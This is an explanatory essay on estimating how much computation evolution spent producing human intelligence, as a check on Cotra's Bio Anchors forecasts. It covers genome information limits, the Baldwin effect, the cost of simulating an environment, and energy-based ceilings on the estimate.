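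These figures only illustrate the scale of the gap, because two updates a second and one part in ten thousand are both assumptions. The calculation also treats one brain update as equal to one generation of genetic change, though Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. But a generation of selection acts on many genes across an entire population, whereas people often spend years learning what their neighbours already know.

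What an animal learns is lost when it dies. Meanderingmoose concludes from this that neural activity was not what drove evolution forward, so a proper count of evolution's computation should be far higher. Pope argues from the same fact that evolution wasted almost all of its computation, and that developers can do much better by not deleting their models. These conclusions are compatible, because repeating evolution faithfully could take an enormous amount of computation while good engineering avoids most of it.

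Pope notes that the best known way to use an AI computing budget is one large training run, not millions of tiny runs with slightly different designs. Developers experiment with designs mostly on small models. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run. Evolution had no final run, and all its computation went into separate runs, something like 10^31 of them on Cotra's figures.

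Culture also matters much more for the lifetime anchor than for the evolution anchor. Roughly 10^11 people have ever been born. If every one of them had lived to 32, their brains would have performed about 10^35 FLOP, which is a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution, so including culture barely changes the evolution anchor. The lifetime anchor counts only one adult's brain, but an educated adult depends on discoveries by many earlier people. If a developer had to recreate both a human learner and the knowledge people have accumulated, the lifetime figure could be too low by as much as eleven orders of magnitude. In practice, developers train language models on text that people have already written, so they get much of that knowledge without repeating the computation that produced it.

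### How learning can guide the search over genomes

Meanderingmoose is right that learning doesn't rewrite an animal's genes, but learning can still influence which genes spread. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and each connection has its own gene. A gene marked 1 makes the connection, a gene marked 0 leaves it out, and a gene marked "?" installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible networks is useful, and a network with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none. The organism learns by setting all its switches at random in each trial. If it finds the good network,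 it keeps those settings.

According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), each generation has 1,000 organisms, and each organism gets up to 1,000 trials to find the good network. At the start, half of the genes are "?", a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Organisms that find the good network earlier are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit their genes, including the question marks, but not the switch settings they found.

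Without learning, the simulation never solved the problem. A random generation of 1,000 organisms has about one chance in a thousand of containing the good network. Even when it appears, mating with a different organism will probably break up the combination, so on average a good organism has less than one good descendant in the next generation.

With learning, an organism can succeed as long as none of its genes is 0. The chance of that at the start is 0.75^20, so about 3 of the first 1,000 organisms qualify. A typical one of these has 13 switches, which can be set in 8,192 ways, and 1,000 guesses give it about an 11% chance. One with only 10 switches has a chance of about 62%. On average, about 0.6 organisms in the first generation find the good network, compared with 0.001 without learning. Selection can therefore favour genomes that are nearly correct over those that are not. After about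 20 generations the 0 genes had disappeared, and the rest had settled at about 55% 1s and 45% question marks. The question marks persist because an organism with only a few switches finds the right settings almost at once, so it gains little from having them fixed in its genes.

Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. This is consistent with their first generation, in which up to a million learning trials yield about 0.6 successes, while a million new organisms with fixed networks would yield about one.

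In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning reduced the number of organisms needed but not the number of guesses, which matters for an estimate of computation. Twenty generations contain 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million that a search without learning would need on average. But those organisms could make up to 20 million guesses between them, while a program could check every possible network in about a million. Needing fewer organisms is a great advantage in nature, where a guess takes much less time and energy than growing a new animal. On a computer that has to run the network for every guess, the advantage could vanish unless the learner does something better than guessing. Hinton and Nowlan expected better learning procedures to strengthen the effect.

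The simulation is also deliberately extreme. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* observes that it uses random search rather than learning in the usual sense. Downing, in *Development and the Baldwin Effect*, notes that each gene maps directly onto one trait, with no development in between. Hinton and Nowlan wrote that the Baldwin effect matters little if small genetic improvements usually bring small gains in fitness, because selection can then make progress without help from learning. Nobody knows how often real evolution faced problems like the one they simulated.

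Still, the simulation shows that the two levels are not independent. Neural activity during a lifetime can determine whether the search over genomes succeeds, so a program that left out learning might need far more generations, or might fail. This gives neural operations a larger role than meanderingmoose allows, but not an exclusive one, because anything that rewards a partly correct genome can help the search. Hinton and Nowlan argued that the growth of the body can guide evolution as learning does. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, putting organisms into groups of four that succeed if, for each of the 20 traits, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to about 16, and then slowly towards 20.

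### Which part of AI development matches which level

The research organisation Epoch AI notes that there is no single obvious answer to how much compute "trained" the human brain. The answer depends on which part of AI development one matches with each of evolution's two levels.

| Reading | Search over generations | One animal's life | Genome | Compute to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution as training | Training the model | Running the model to score it | The model's parameters | All the scoring, about 10^41 FLOP on Cotra's count |
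| Evolution as automated design | A program that searches for learning algorithms | A complete training run | The training code | The number of runs times the cost of each |
| Evolution as engineering | Researchers inventing and testing methods | A complete training run | The training code, including rewards | One run, about 10^24 FLOP before adjustments, plus experiments |

The genome anchor belongs with the first reading. The AI safety centre CeSIA notes that the anchor implicitly assumes a training process with the same structure as evolution. The genome plays the same part in the evolution anchor, but the genome anchor's median is much lower because Cotra based the number of trials on machine learning experience instead of counting animals.

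Automated design matches what natural selection did most closely, and the fitness-evaluation reply works best on this reading. It is also the way to develop AI that takes the most computation, since every change to the code requires a new training run. Byrnes's reading, which treats evolution as engineering, is closer to how laboratories work, but on that reading 10^41 FLOP is the computation evolution used for a job that researchers do by other means.

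Large language models do not fit any row neatly. Engineers design the architecture and the learning rule, as in Byrnes's reading, and a single long training run then fills the parameters with knowledge, as a lifetime fills a brain. But the trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 had learned to learn in this limited sense, and that an automated search had produced the ability. To that extent, gradient descent produced an ability to learn, as evolution did, but within one training run and without restarting a learner from scratch for every change.

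## Measuring evolution's work by the information in the genome

Counting neural operations measures the computation needed to test genomes. If natural selection was improving the genome, forecasters could instead measure how much information it added to the genome, or count how many genomes it tested. Cotra's genome anchor, which is based on the size of the genome, has a median estimate tens of millions of times lower than the evolution anchor's, although the same history produced both the genome and the brain.

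### How much information the genome holds

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values and so can store two bits, which gives the whole sequence a capacity of about 6×10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. A random sequence of the same length would have the same capacity.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reports that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. That share could hold at most 9×10^8 bits, or about 110 megabytes. It probably holds less, because many alternative sequences would work equally well. The rest of the genome may also store a considerable amount of information about traits that many genes influence, because selection could act on a very large number of sites there, too weakly to detect at any one of them.

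The computer scientist Eric Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?* gives a much lower estimate for the program in human DNA, about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, according to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*. None of these figures separates the information for the brain from that for the rest of the body. The main attempt to do so relies on a limit to how fast selection can add information, and biologists disagree about that limit.

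### How fast selection can add information

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Kimura defined genetic information by how improbable an organism's genes would be if they had come together by chance. He showed that selection adds this information in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. He put that loss at 0.199 per generation in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.29 bits. Kimura estimated that animals had gained about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

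Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit from his 1995 paper. If each pair of parents has N offspring, selection can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. With four offspring, of which two survive to breed, selection halves the possibilities and so adds one bit. With sixteen offspring, the limit is three bits. Worden counts only information that shows up in the animals' traits. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to only blue eyes.

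Only part of this gain goes to the brain, and the rest goes to the immune system, the skeleton and everything else. Worden supposes that animals have gone through 100 million generations since brains appeared, and that the brain's share was a tenth of a bit per generation. This gives 10^7 bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, as an approximate upper limit on the information in the design of any animal's brain.

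The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in a 1999 paper and in a textbook chapter on why sex evolved. In his model, each genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. If genomes have 10^8 bits set at random, the average individual has 5×10^7 good ones, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good bits.

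Sex allows the gain to continue. When the survivors mix their genes, their offspring again vary widely, so selection can produce a gain of the same order in the next generation. Without mixing, the population soon consists of near-copies of a few successful individuals, leaving little variation for selection to act on apart from new mutations. MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation without recombination and up to about √G bits with it.

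The same effect invalidated a well-known estimate of the genome's useful content. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, reasoned that every harmful mutation must eventually be removed by one death or one failure to breed. With about one copying error per 10^8 bases per generation, mammals could then maintain at most 10^8 useful bases, or 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky's own simulation did not reproduce this limit, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that the limit fails because, when genes mix, some individuals carry many more harmful mutations than others, so a single death can remove many at once. The amount of information a species can maintain then scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate, and this argument no longer rules out a fully functional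 genome.

Worden objects that MacKay's model is unrealistic because the effects of genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, and an eye or a brain works only if many parts fit together. The objection is strong where one wrong part ruins the whole, but weaker for traits that many genes each influence slightly. Survival in MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank, and they rank in the same order whether each good gene multiplies fitness by the same small factor or adds the same small amount.

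Hledík and colleagues largely explain the disagreement. They measure information by how much selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution, compared with chance alone. For example, selection that fixes the bases at n sites adds 2n bits. They prove that the gain per generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one parent. The bound depends on N because each individual in the next generation is a separate draw that selection can influence.

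The new bound can be N times higher than the limits of Kimura and Worden, which lack the factor N. Selection approaches the new bound only when it acts weakly on each site. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a gene spread faster, which does not change the final result, and in the extreme case the gain falls to the older limits.

The table applies each result to one million generations. The comparison is rough, because the authors define information differently.

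| Source | Assumptions | Bits per generation | Bits after a million generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Fitness loss of 0.199 | 0.29 | 2.9×10^5 |
| Worden | Four offspring per pair, with no selection wasted | 1 | 10^6 |
| MacKay | Genome of 10^8 bits, additive fitness, recombination | Up to about 10^4 | 10^8, complete after tens of thousands of generations |
| Hledík and colleagues | Breeding population of 10^4, C of 0.03, weak selection | 600 | 6×10^8 |

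The figure in the last row is a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think evolution is unlikely to have worked this fast, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The true rate could therefore lie almost anywhere in a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

This uncertainty affects what one can conclude about human intelligence. The human brain grew rapidly over about 2 million years, or roughly 100,000 generations. Worden gives 10,000, but that would make each generation 200 years long. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 10^5 bits to the brain's design in that time, or 1% of Worden's limit for the whole history of brains. Worden concludes that the human brain has more circuits than other primates' brains but few new kinds of circuit. If so, selection did nearly all the design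 work in earlier animals, most of which had far smaller brains. But at 600 bits per generation, selection could have added 6×10^7 bits in the same period, six times Worden's limit. Worden's conclusion may still be right, but the speed limit alone does not establish it.

### Baum's count of creatures

Another way to measure evolution's work is to count the genomes it tested. Baum's very rough estimate was 10^35 creatures, within the range of 10^30 to 10^40 that Shulman and Bostrom attribute to him. Cotra's total is enough for 10^31 worm lives, near the bottom of that range.

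Baum compared this count with the number of trials that a brute-force search would need. A program that is n bits long has about 2^n possible versions, so 10^30 trials are enough to try every program of about 100 bits, and 10^40 trials are enough for about 133 bits. Brute force therefore could not have found a program of 80 million bits, whichever end of Baum's range for the number of creatures is right.

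Baum concluded that evolution's search must have exploited some structure in the problem. Natural selection improves organisms step by step, and tests each change in the context of everything that already works. He also thought that the search had improved over time as genes evolved that act as switches, such as one that triggers the growth of an eye. Later mutations could then rearrange whole working parts instead of changing single bases at random.

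Baum imagined an algorithm that finds the best n-bit program after only n^4 trials, to show how much difference structure could make. For 80 million bits this comes to 4×10^31 trials, which is within the range of his count. But the fourth power is only an illustration, and the same program would take 5×10^23 trials with n^3 and 3×10^39 with n^5. The number of trials therefore can't be worked out from the program's length alone. Palermo adds that evolution may not resemble a search for one best program, since it is unclear whether humans or ants are the fitter organism.

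### Deriving the genome anchor

Cotra needed a number of trials too, but took it from machine learning. As in her neural network hypotheses, she multiplied operations per second of experience, seconds per trial and the number of trials. The first term is again 10^16 FLOP. The second is about five years, or 1.6×10^8 seconds, because the anchor assumes that AI needs some ability that evolution could test only over a generation, such as learning new skills quickly. She calculated the third term from the number of parameters, which she set at 7.5×10^8, one for each byte of the genome. Her median implies about 2×10^9 trials, or between two and three per parameter:

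10^16 × 1.6×10^8 × 2×10^9 ≈ 3×10^33 FLOP

This is about 7.5 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, even though each five-year trial takes 1.6×10^24 FLOP, about 10^14 times as much as the life of a worm. The evolution anchor allows 10^31 worm lives, which is about 5×10^21 times the number of trials in the genome anchor. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the gap between the two anchors. The gap comes from assuming that a training program can set each parameter with two or three trials, when natural selection used about 10^22 lives for every byte.

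The choice of 7.5×10^8 parameters matters much less. Cotra acknowledged that a more careful version would count only the part of the genome that affects the brain. If the number of trials fell in proportion, Baum's figure of 10 megabytes would lower the median to about 4×10^31 FLOP, and Worden's figure of 1.25 megabytes would lower it to about 5×10^30 FLOP.

Cotra doubted the anchor for several reasons. On one interpretation, the anchor implies that researchers could soon design a model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes but as much activity as a brain. Each parameter would take part in about ten million operations per second, whereas a parameter in an ordinary network takes part in between one and a hundred operations each time the network runs. To design such a model, researchers would have to understand how genes direct the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good.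 Such small models would also save a lot of money, so Cotra expected that researchers would already be using them if they were easy to design. There was also little evidence that gradient descent could find good solutions among them.

Cotra found another interpretation more plausible, in which developers would train a network of ordinary size, mostly on short tasks, and the genome would indicate only how many of the very long trials to add. The genome is small, so perhaps there is little that takes a learner several years to pick up.

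Cotra remained sceptical of both versions after applying the approach to mice, whose genome is about the same size as the human one. A model with a tenth of a mouse brain's activity would run at 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. If it needed one hour-long trial for each byte of the genome, training would take 2.7×10^23 FLOP and cost about $2 million at 2020 prices. Cotra thought such a model should learn new video games about as well as a person, but researchers had made various attempts by 2020 and had not produced one.

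This evidence is weaker now because language models have become much better at picking up new tasks from instructions and examples. But the leading models have far more parameters than the genome has bytes, so their success does not show that a genome-sized set of parameters would be enough. The test also has the same weakness as Cotra's case against the lifetime anchor, since training may take little compute only for someone who already knows the right design.

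### Growing a large network from a small one

Zador and his colleagues built a compression algorithm that directly tests whether a small set of numbers can specify a capable network. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a list of all the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, about a hundred thousand to a million times more than the genome can hold. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, not a list of connections. The worm *C. elegans* could store such a list, because its genome can hold 2×10^8 bits and a complete table of the possible connections between its 302 neurons needs only about 9×10^4.

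In the experiments, a small "genomic" network supplies the rules. It receives labels for two neurons in a larger network and calculates how strong the connection between them should be. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small network to reproduce the large one's connections. They then used the small network to generate a new large network and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits. Finally, they measured how well a newly generated network performed before it was trained.

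| Task | Compression | Performance before training | Ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | About 3,500-fold | Nearly as good as after training | Reached after several hundred games |
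| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Nearly as good as after training | Reached after several thousand attempts |

Fewer than 2,000 parameters generated a network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The genome anchor would need much stronger compression, because Cotra estimated that an ordinary network with a brain's activity would have about 3×10^14 parameters, some 400,000 times the number of bytes in the genome. Larger networks might compress further, since the smallest possible set of rules grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but the experiments did not test networks anywhere near the size Cotra estimated.

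The genome anchor also depends on finding an ability to learn quickly, and the results on that are less encouraging. The generated photograph-sorting networks started at a higher level but improved at the same pace as networks that started from random connections. Rules from the digit task even slowed learning slightly when the researchers switched to pictures of clothing. Some rules did carry over, since a network that reads house numbers learned faster when the researchers used the photograph rules for only its first two layers than when they copied those layers directly.

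Shuvaev and colleagues did not reduce the computation needed to find the rules, either. They trained the full-sized network in every cycle and used gradient descent for both networks. They also fed what each large network had learned back into its "genome", which animals cannot do. The experiments therefore show that a short description can exist, but cannot show how much computation natural selection needed to find one.

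### From bits to FLOP

The human brain's starting design can be described in no more than the 750 megabytes of the genome, given a cell that can read the genome and a world to grow up in. But a short description can be very hard to find. A 100-bit password fits on one line, but guessing it takes about 10^30 attempts.

Converting bits into FLOP also requires the number of tests per bit and the computation per test. For natural selection, the bound that Hledík and colleagues proved gives a minimum number of tests. They note that in a genetic algorithm the population size is the number of fitness evaluations, and that the maximum gain in information is proportional to it. With the values in their example, each individual contributes at most 0.06 bits, so 6×10^8 bits require at least 10^10 individuals. The minimum computation is 10^20 FLOP if each test is the life of a worm and 10^34 FLOP if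 each is a human life up to the age of 32, a difference of fourteen orders of magnitude for the same amount of information.

There is no corresponding maximum. Selection has to keep removing harmful mutations to preserve what a genome already contains, so a species can go through millions of generations without gaining any information. Most of the animals in Cotra's count also belonged to species that were not human ancestors, and what those species gained separately never reached the human genome. Dividing her 10^41 FLOP by Kimura's 10^8 bits gives 10^33 FLOP per bit, but this average includes the computation used for maintenance and on other branches of life, so it does not indicate how much computation a developer would need to find one more useful bit.

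## Which computation to count: neurons, bodies or the environment

Natural selection tested whole animals in a physical world, but Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only their neurons. Critics who tried to include bodies and the environment have arrived at totals as high as 10^70 FLOP. The totals differ so much partly because critics often don't distinguish what evolution physically did from what a computer would have to do to repeat it.

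The two amounts can differ in either direction. A raindrop runs down a window without anyone calculating its path, but predicting every turn would take an enormous amount of arithmetic. A video game can show convincing rain with very little arithmetic, because the rain only has to look right. Forecasters want to know how much computation a rerun of evolution would take, but their main reason for thinking a rerun would work is that evolution succeeded once in the real world, where no details were left out.

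### Why neurons need a world and a body

A program can't compute how an animal's neurons fire without data on what the animal sees, smells and touches. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere argues that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the world as well as the brains in it. He compares this with training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. That training requires tracking the board as well as running the neural network.

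Sempere doesn't dispute the neuron count, and he believes that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He objects that 10^41 FLOP would not be enough for such a rerun, so it can't be an upper bound. He could not say how large the error was. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the argument, told him that an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, but a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

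Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, rerunning evolution would require an environment as complex as the Earth's and bodies, or at least the sensors and limbs that connect a brain to its surroundings. Lin thought virtual reality was already good enough that the environment wouldn't hold up progress. But she also thought running it could take a significant share of the total computation, though she didn't estimate how much.

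Bodies matter because an animal's actions change what it senses next. When a fish turns, it sees something different, and when it bites, the prey reacts. A fixed recording of the world would therefore not be enough unless it covered every action the animal might take.

### What a simulated world would cost

Sempere's least computationally demanding example is Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks with simple physics. The recommended hardware runs at about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. Running one such world for 10^16 seconds would take 5×10^27 FLOP, which is 20 trillion times less than Cotra's total.

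At the other extreme, Sempere suggested simulating a planet the size of the Earth with a realistic atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt put this at 4×10^29 FLOP or more, assuming that the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at its peak speed for the whole period. They note that the real figure would be lower. The machine simulated a day of weather in 1,518 seconds, using about 4×10^16 FLOP. At that rate, 10^16 seconds of weather would take 5×10^27 FLOP, the same as one game of Minecraft. Sempere also mentions a newer weather computer that runs at 6×10^16 FLOP/s. In 10^16 seconds it would perform 6×10^32 FLOP, which is still about a hundred million times less than the estimate for neurons.

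These comparisons, which suggest that simulating the environment would take almost no computation, leave out most of what animals respond to. A global weather model divides the atmosphere into cells that are kilometres wide, but a nematode may spend its whole life in a handful of soil. Minecraft keeps only the area around each player active, and a simulation of evolution would have to do the same for about 10^21 animals.

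Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Sempere that if the neurons take 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, adding 4×10^24 for the environment raises the total by only 40%, which makes no difference to an estimate this rough. Spread over the Earth's 5×10^14 square metres, that gives each square metre nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. Each 10-metre square gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card, which Kokotajlo thought was probably enough for detailed physics. A programmer could also make the planet smaller or move computing power to wherever the animals were.

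This plan has practical difficulties. Water, weather and animals all cross from one square to the next, so neighbouring computers would have to exchange data constantly. The program would also need memory to ensure that a region it stops updating still makes sense when an animal returns. But these difficulties would probably not change the total by many orders of magnitude.

The number of animals is a bigger problem. On Cotra's figures, an average 10-metre square contains about 200 million nematodes, so each worm's share of the budget is 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s, about what a modest graphics card provides, would take 10^32 FLOP/s and bring the total to 10^48 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude more than the total for neurons. Kokotajlo doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred to divide the budget among about 10 billion human-sized animals. Each would then get 4×10^14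 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

| Simulated world | FLOP per simulated second | Total over 10^16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-grade world | 5×10^11 | 5×10^27 |
| The atmosphere, as modelled on the Earth Simulator | 5×10^11 | 5×10^27 |
| A modern weather computer running in real time | 6×10^16 | 6×10^32 |
| About 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre square | 4×10^24 | 4×10^40 |
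| A graphics card for every nematode | 10^32 | 10^48 |

A graphics card per worm is almost certainly excessive. It would do ten million times as much computation for a worm's surroundings as for its nervous system, and 302 neurons can't use that much detail. A worm responds to touch, temperature and a range of chemicals, and a program can represent those signals with far fewer numbers than a game needs to draw a landscape.

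### How simple the world could be

Cotra assumed that simulating the environment would take little computation compared with running the model. For a model that works only with text, code, images and sound, the environment is just stored data and takes almost no computation. As she understood it, programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. If that also held for a rerun of evolution, the total would only double, to 2×10^41 FLOP. She thought it possible, but wasn't confident, that very abstract mathematical environments, which take little computation to run, could still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. Shulman and Bostrom's point that an engineer could leave out parasites also supports simulating a simpler world.

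The board and rules of Go take almost no computation to simulate, yet a later version of AlphaGo became highly skilled by playing only against itself. The difficulty came from its opponent, which was a copy of the same network. In nature, too, predators, prey, rivals and mates are among the hardest things an animal has to deal with. Cotra's total already includes their neurons, so a simulation would only have to add their bodies and the physical surroundings. However, AlphaGo learned nothing except Go, so its success is weak evidence that a simple world could produce general intelligence.

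Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. Every simplification had a drawback. A smaller planet has fewer habitats and organisms, so useful mutations arise less often. A program could skip the long periods when little changed, but nobody knows which of them mattered. It could simulate only what animals can perceive, but microbes that no animal can see have greatly influenced human evolution.

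They also saw a deeper problem: simplifying the world defeats the purpose of the anchor, because the figure would then depend on a guess about what evolution needed rather than on what it used. The more a programmer leaves out, the less computation the rerun needs, but the weaker evolution's success is as evidence that the rerun would succeed. This matters little for a central estimate, where doubling the neuron count is a reasonable allowance for the world. But anyone who treats 10^41 FLOP as a ceiling has to argue that the missing detail was unimportant, and evolution provides no test of that claim.

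### Counting every atom

One way to avoid guessing which computation to count is to count all of it, as meanderingmoose tried to do in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* by counting atoms. The essay assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. It counts one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds.

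The essay gives the results as 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but both are arithmetical slips. The stated factors multiply to 10^44 atoms, and so to 10^60 operations:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60

This is 10^19 times Cotra's total, not the 10^30 times that the essay reports.

The factor of 10^6 has no stated basis, and it is much too high if only living things count and much too low if the oceans count too. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, put the mass of all living things at about 2×10^12 tonnes. If living matter in general has as many atoms per kilogram as a person does, that is about 3×10^41 atoms, a few hundred times fewer than 10^44. The Earth's 1.4×10^21 litres of water contain about 10^47 atoms.

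One operation per atom per second is also far too few, as meanderingmoose acknowledges. Chemists usually simulate molecules in time steps of about 10^−15 seconds, which alone would raise the total to 10^75. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the computation required also grows faster than the number of atoms when every atom can affect the others.

Meanderingmoose's total is a very rough estimate of the computation a computer would need to simulate evolution at one chosen level of detail, although he presents it as the computation evolution did. He acknowledges that the right level might instead be whole cells or quantum states, and the total would change enormously with the choice. Simulating every atom would require almost no assumptions about which details matter, but it would include the movement of every water molecule inside every worm, and there is no reason to think that intelligence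 depended on that.

### Life without neurons

Some researchers have tried to measure the information processing of living things without simulating their atoms. Plants, fungi and bacteria have no neurons, but their cells respond to signals and switch genes on and off. Animal bodies do a lot of this too, for example when an immune system learns to recognise an infection.

Landenmark and colleagues counted the reading of one DNA base as one operation. They estimated that the world's organisms contain 5.3×10^37 bases of DNA. Enzymes copy DNA into RNA at about 30 bases per second, so the researchers multiplied the two numbers to get a potential speed of about 10^39 operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to about 10^55 operations.

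The true figure must be much lower. Landenmark and colleagues note that only about a quarter of the genes in the bacterium *E. coli* are active at 37°C, and that the share in nature is probably far smaller. The multiplication also treats thirty bases per second, the speed of one enzyme moving along a strand, as the rate for every base. That would require a separate enzyme for each base, and enzymes are much too big to fit that closely together. With one enzyme for every thousand bases, the total would fall to about 10^52. Animals hold less than 1% of the DNA, so most of this activity takes place in plants and microbes.

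*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) proposes a much faster operation. Many cells contain protein fibres with networks of light-absorbing molecules. Kurian's group found experimentally that these molecules can share a single photon and release it faster than any would alone, even at room temperature. Kurian treats this as a possible way of processing information and sets an upper limit of about 10^13 operations per second for each fibre.

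The total then depends on the number of fibres. Plants, animals, fungi and other organisms with complex cells contain about 465 billion tonnes of carbon. At one billionth of a gram per cell and 100 fibres per cell, they could perform about 5×10^41 operations per second. Kurian multiplies this rate by the age of the Earth and gives a limit of 10^60 operations. But the Earth is about 1.4×10^17 seconds old, so these inputs give about 7×10^58. Kurian's main conjecture is that life's limit is the square root of the 10^120 operations the observable universe could have performed. The lower total weakens that conjecture, but the difference matters little for a comparison with 10^41.

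Kurian also estimated the computation done by neurons. Animals contain about 2 billion tonnes of carbon, and Kurian assigns 1% of it to brains. At one billionth of a gram per neuron and 1,000 operations per neuron per second, this gives about 2×10^25 operations per second, close to Cotra's rate of 10^25. The agreement is partly luck, because Kurian assumes about a fifteenth as many neurons as Cotra's worms have, but thirty times as many operations for each. It is still reassuring, because Kurian started from the weight of animals and Cotra from the number of worms.

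Kurian's larger figure is a limit on physical capacity. The experiments show that the fibres release light in an unusual way, but not that cells use this to control anything that affects survival. If cells don't use it, natural selection would not have favoured it, and a rerun of evolution could leave it out.

### How much computation sunlight could power

Energy gives another way to limit what evolution could have done. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, started from the roughly 4×10^24 joules of solar energy that the Earth receives each year. To convert this into computation, he used Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

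E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit takes at least 3×10^−23 joules, so a year of sunlight could power about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four reductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list.

| Reason for the reduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
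| Real systems use far more energy than the minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |

Together these reductions lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of his reductions gives a total of 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

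The human brain provides a check on these numbers. It uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. At body temperature, the energy it uses for one FLOP is enough for about 7 million erasures. Erdil's allowances for erasures per FLOP and for inefficiency multiply to between 1 million and 100 million, a range that includes the brain's figure. In effect, his estimate assumes that between 0.1% and 1% of sunlight powers something as efficient as a human brain.

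An independent energy estimate gives a similar result. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield calculated that about 5.7×10^30 joules of solar energy have been available to living things during evolution. At the brain's efficiency, that would power 3×10^44 FLOP. Winfield also added up the food energy used by populations of seven ancestral species, from single-celled organisms to early humans, and got only 8×10^21 joules. At the efficiency of a whole human body, about 10^13 FLOP per joule, this lower limit comes to about 10^35 FLOP.

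Kurian's maximum is far more than life could sustain on the same budget. The fibres respond to ultraviolet photons, each carrying about 7×10^−19 joules. If every operation used up one photon, 5×10^41 operations per second would take more than two million times the power that the Earth gets from the Sun. Kurian calculates that a human brain working at the limit would use up to about 100,000 watts, some 5,000 times what a brain uses.

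Ahuja and Schmidt revised Erdil's method by replacing Landauer's limit with human efficiency. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight does less computing than a joule used by a person, so converting all of the sunlight at the human rate should give a ceiling. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy a person uses per FLOP. The ceiling is 2×10^40 FLOP if they count the energy used by the whole body and 6×10^40 if they count only the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses are far lower, at 2×10^37 and 9×10^37.

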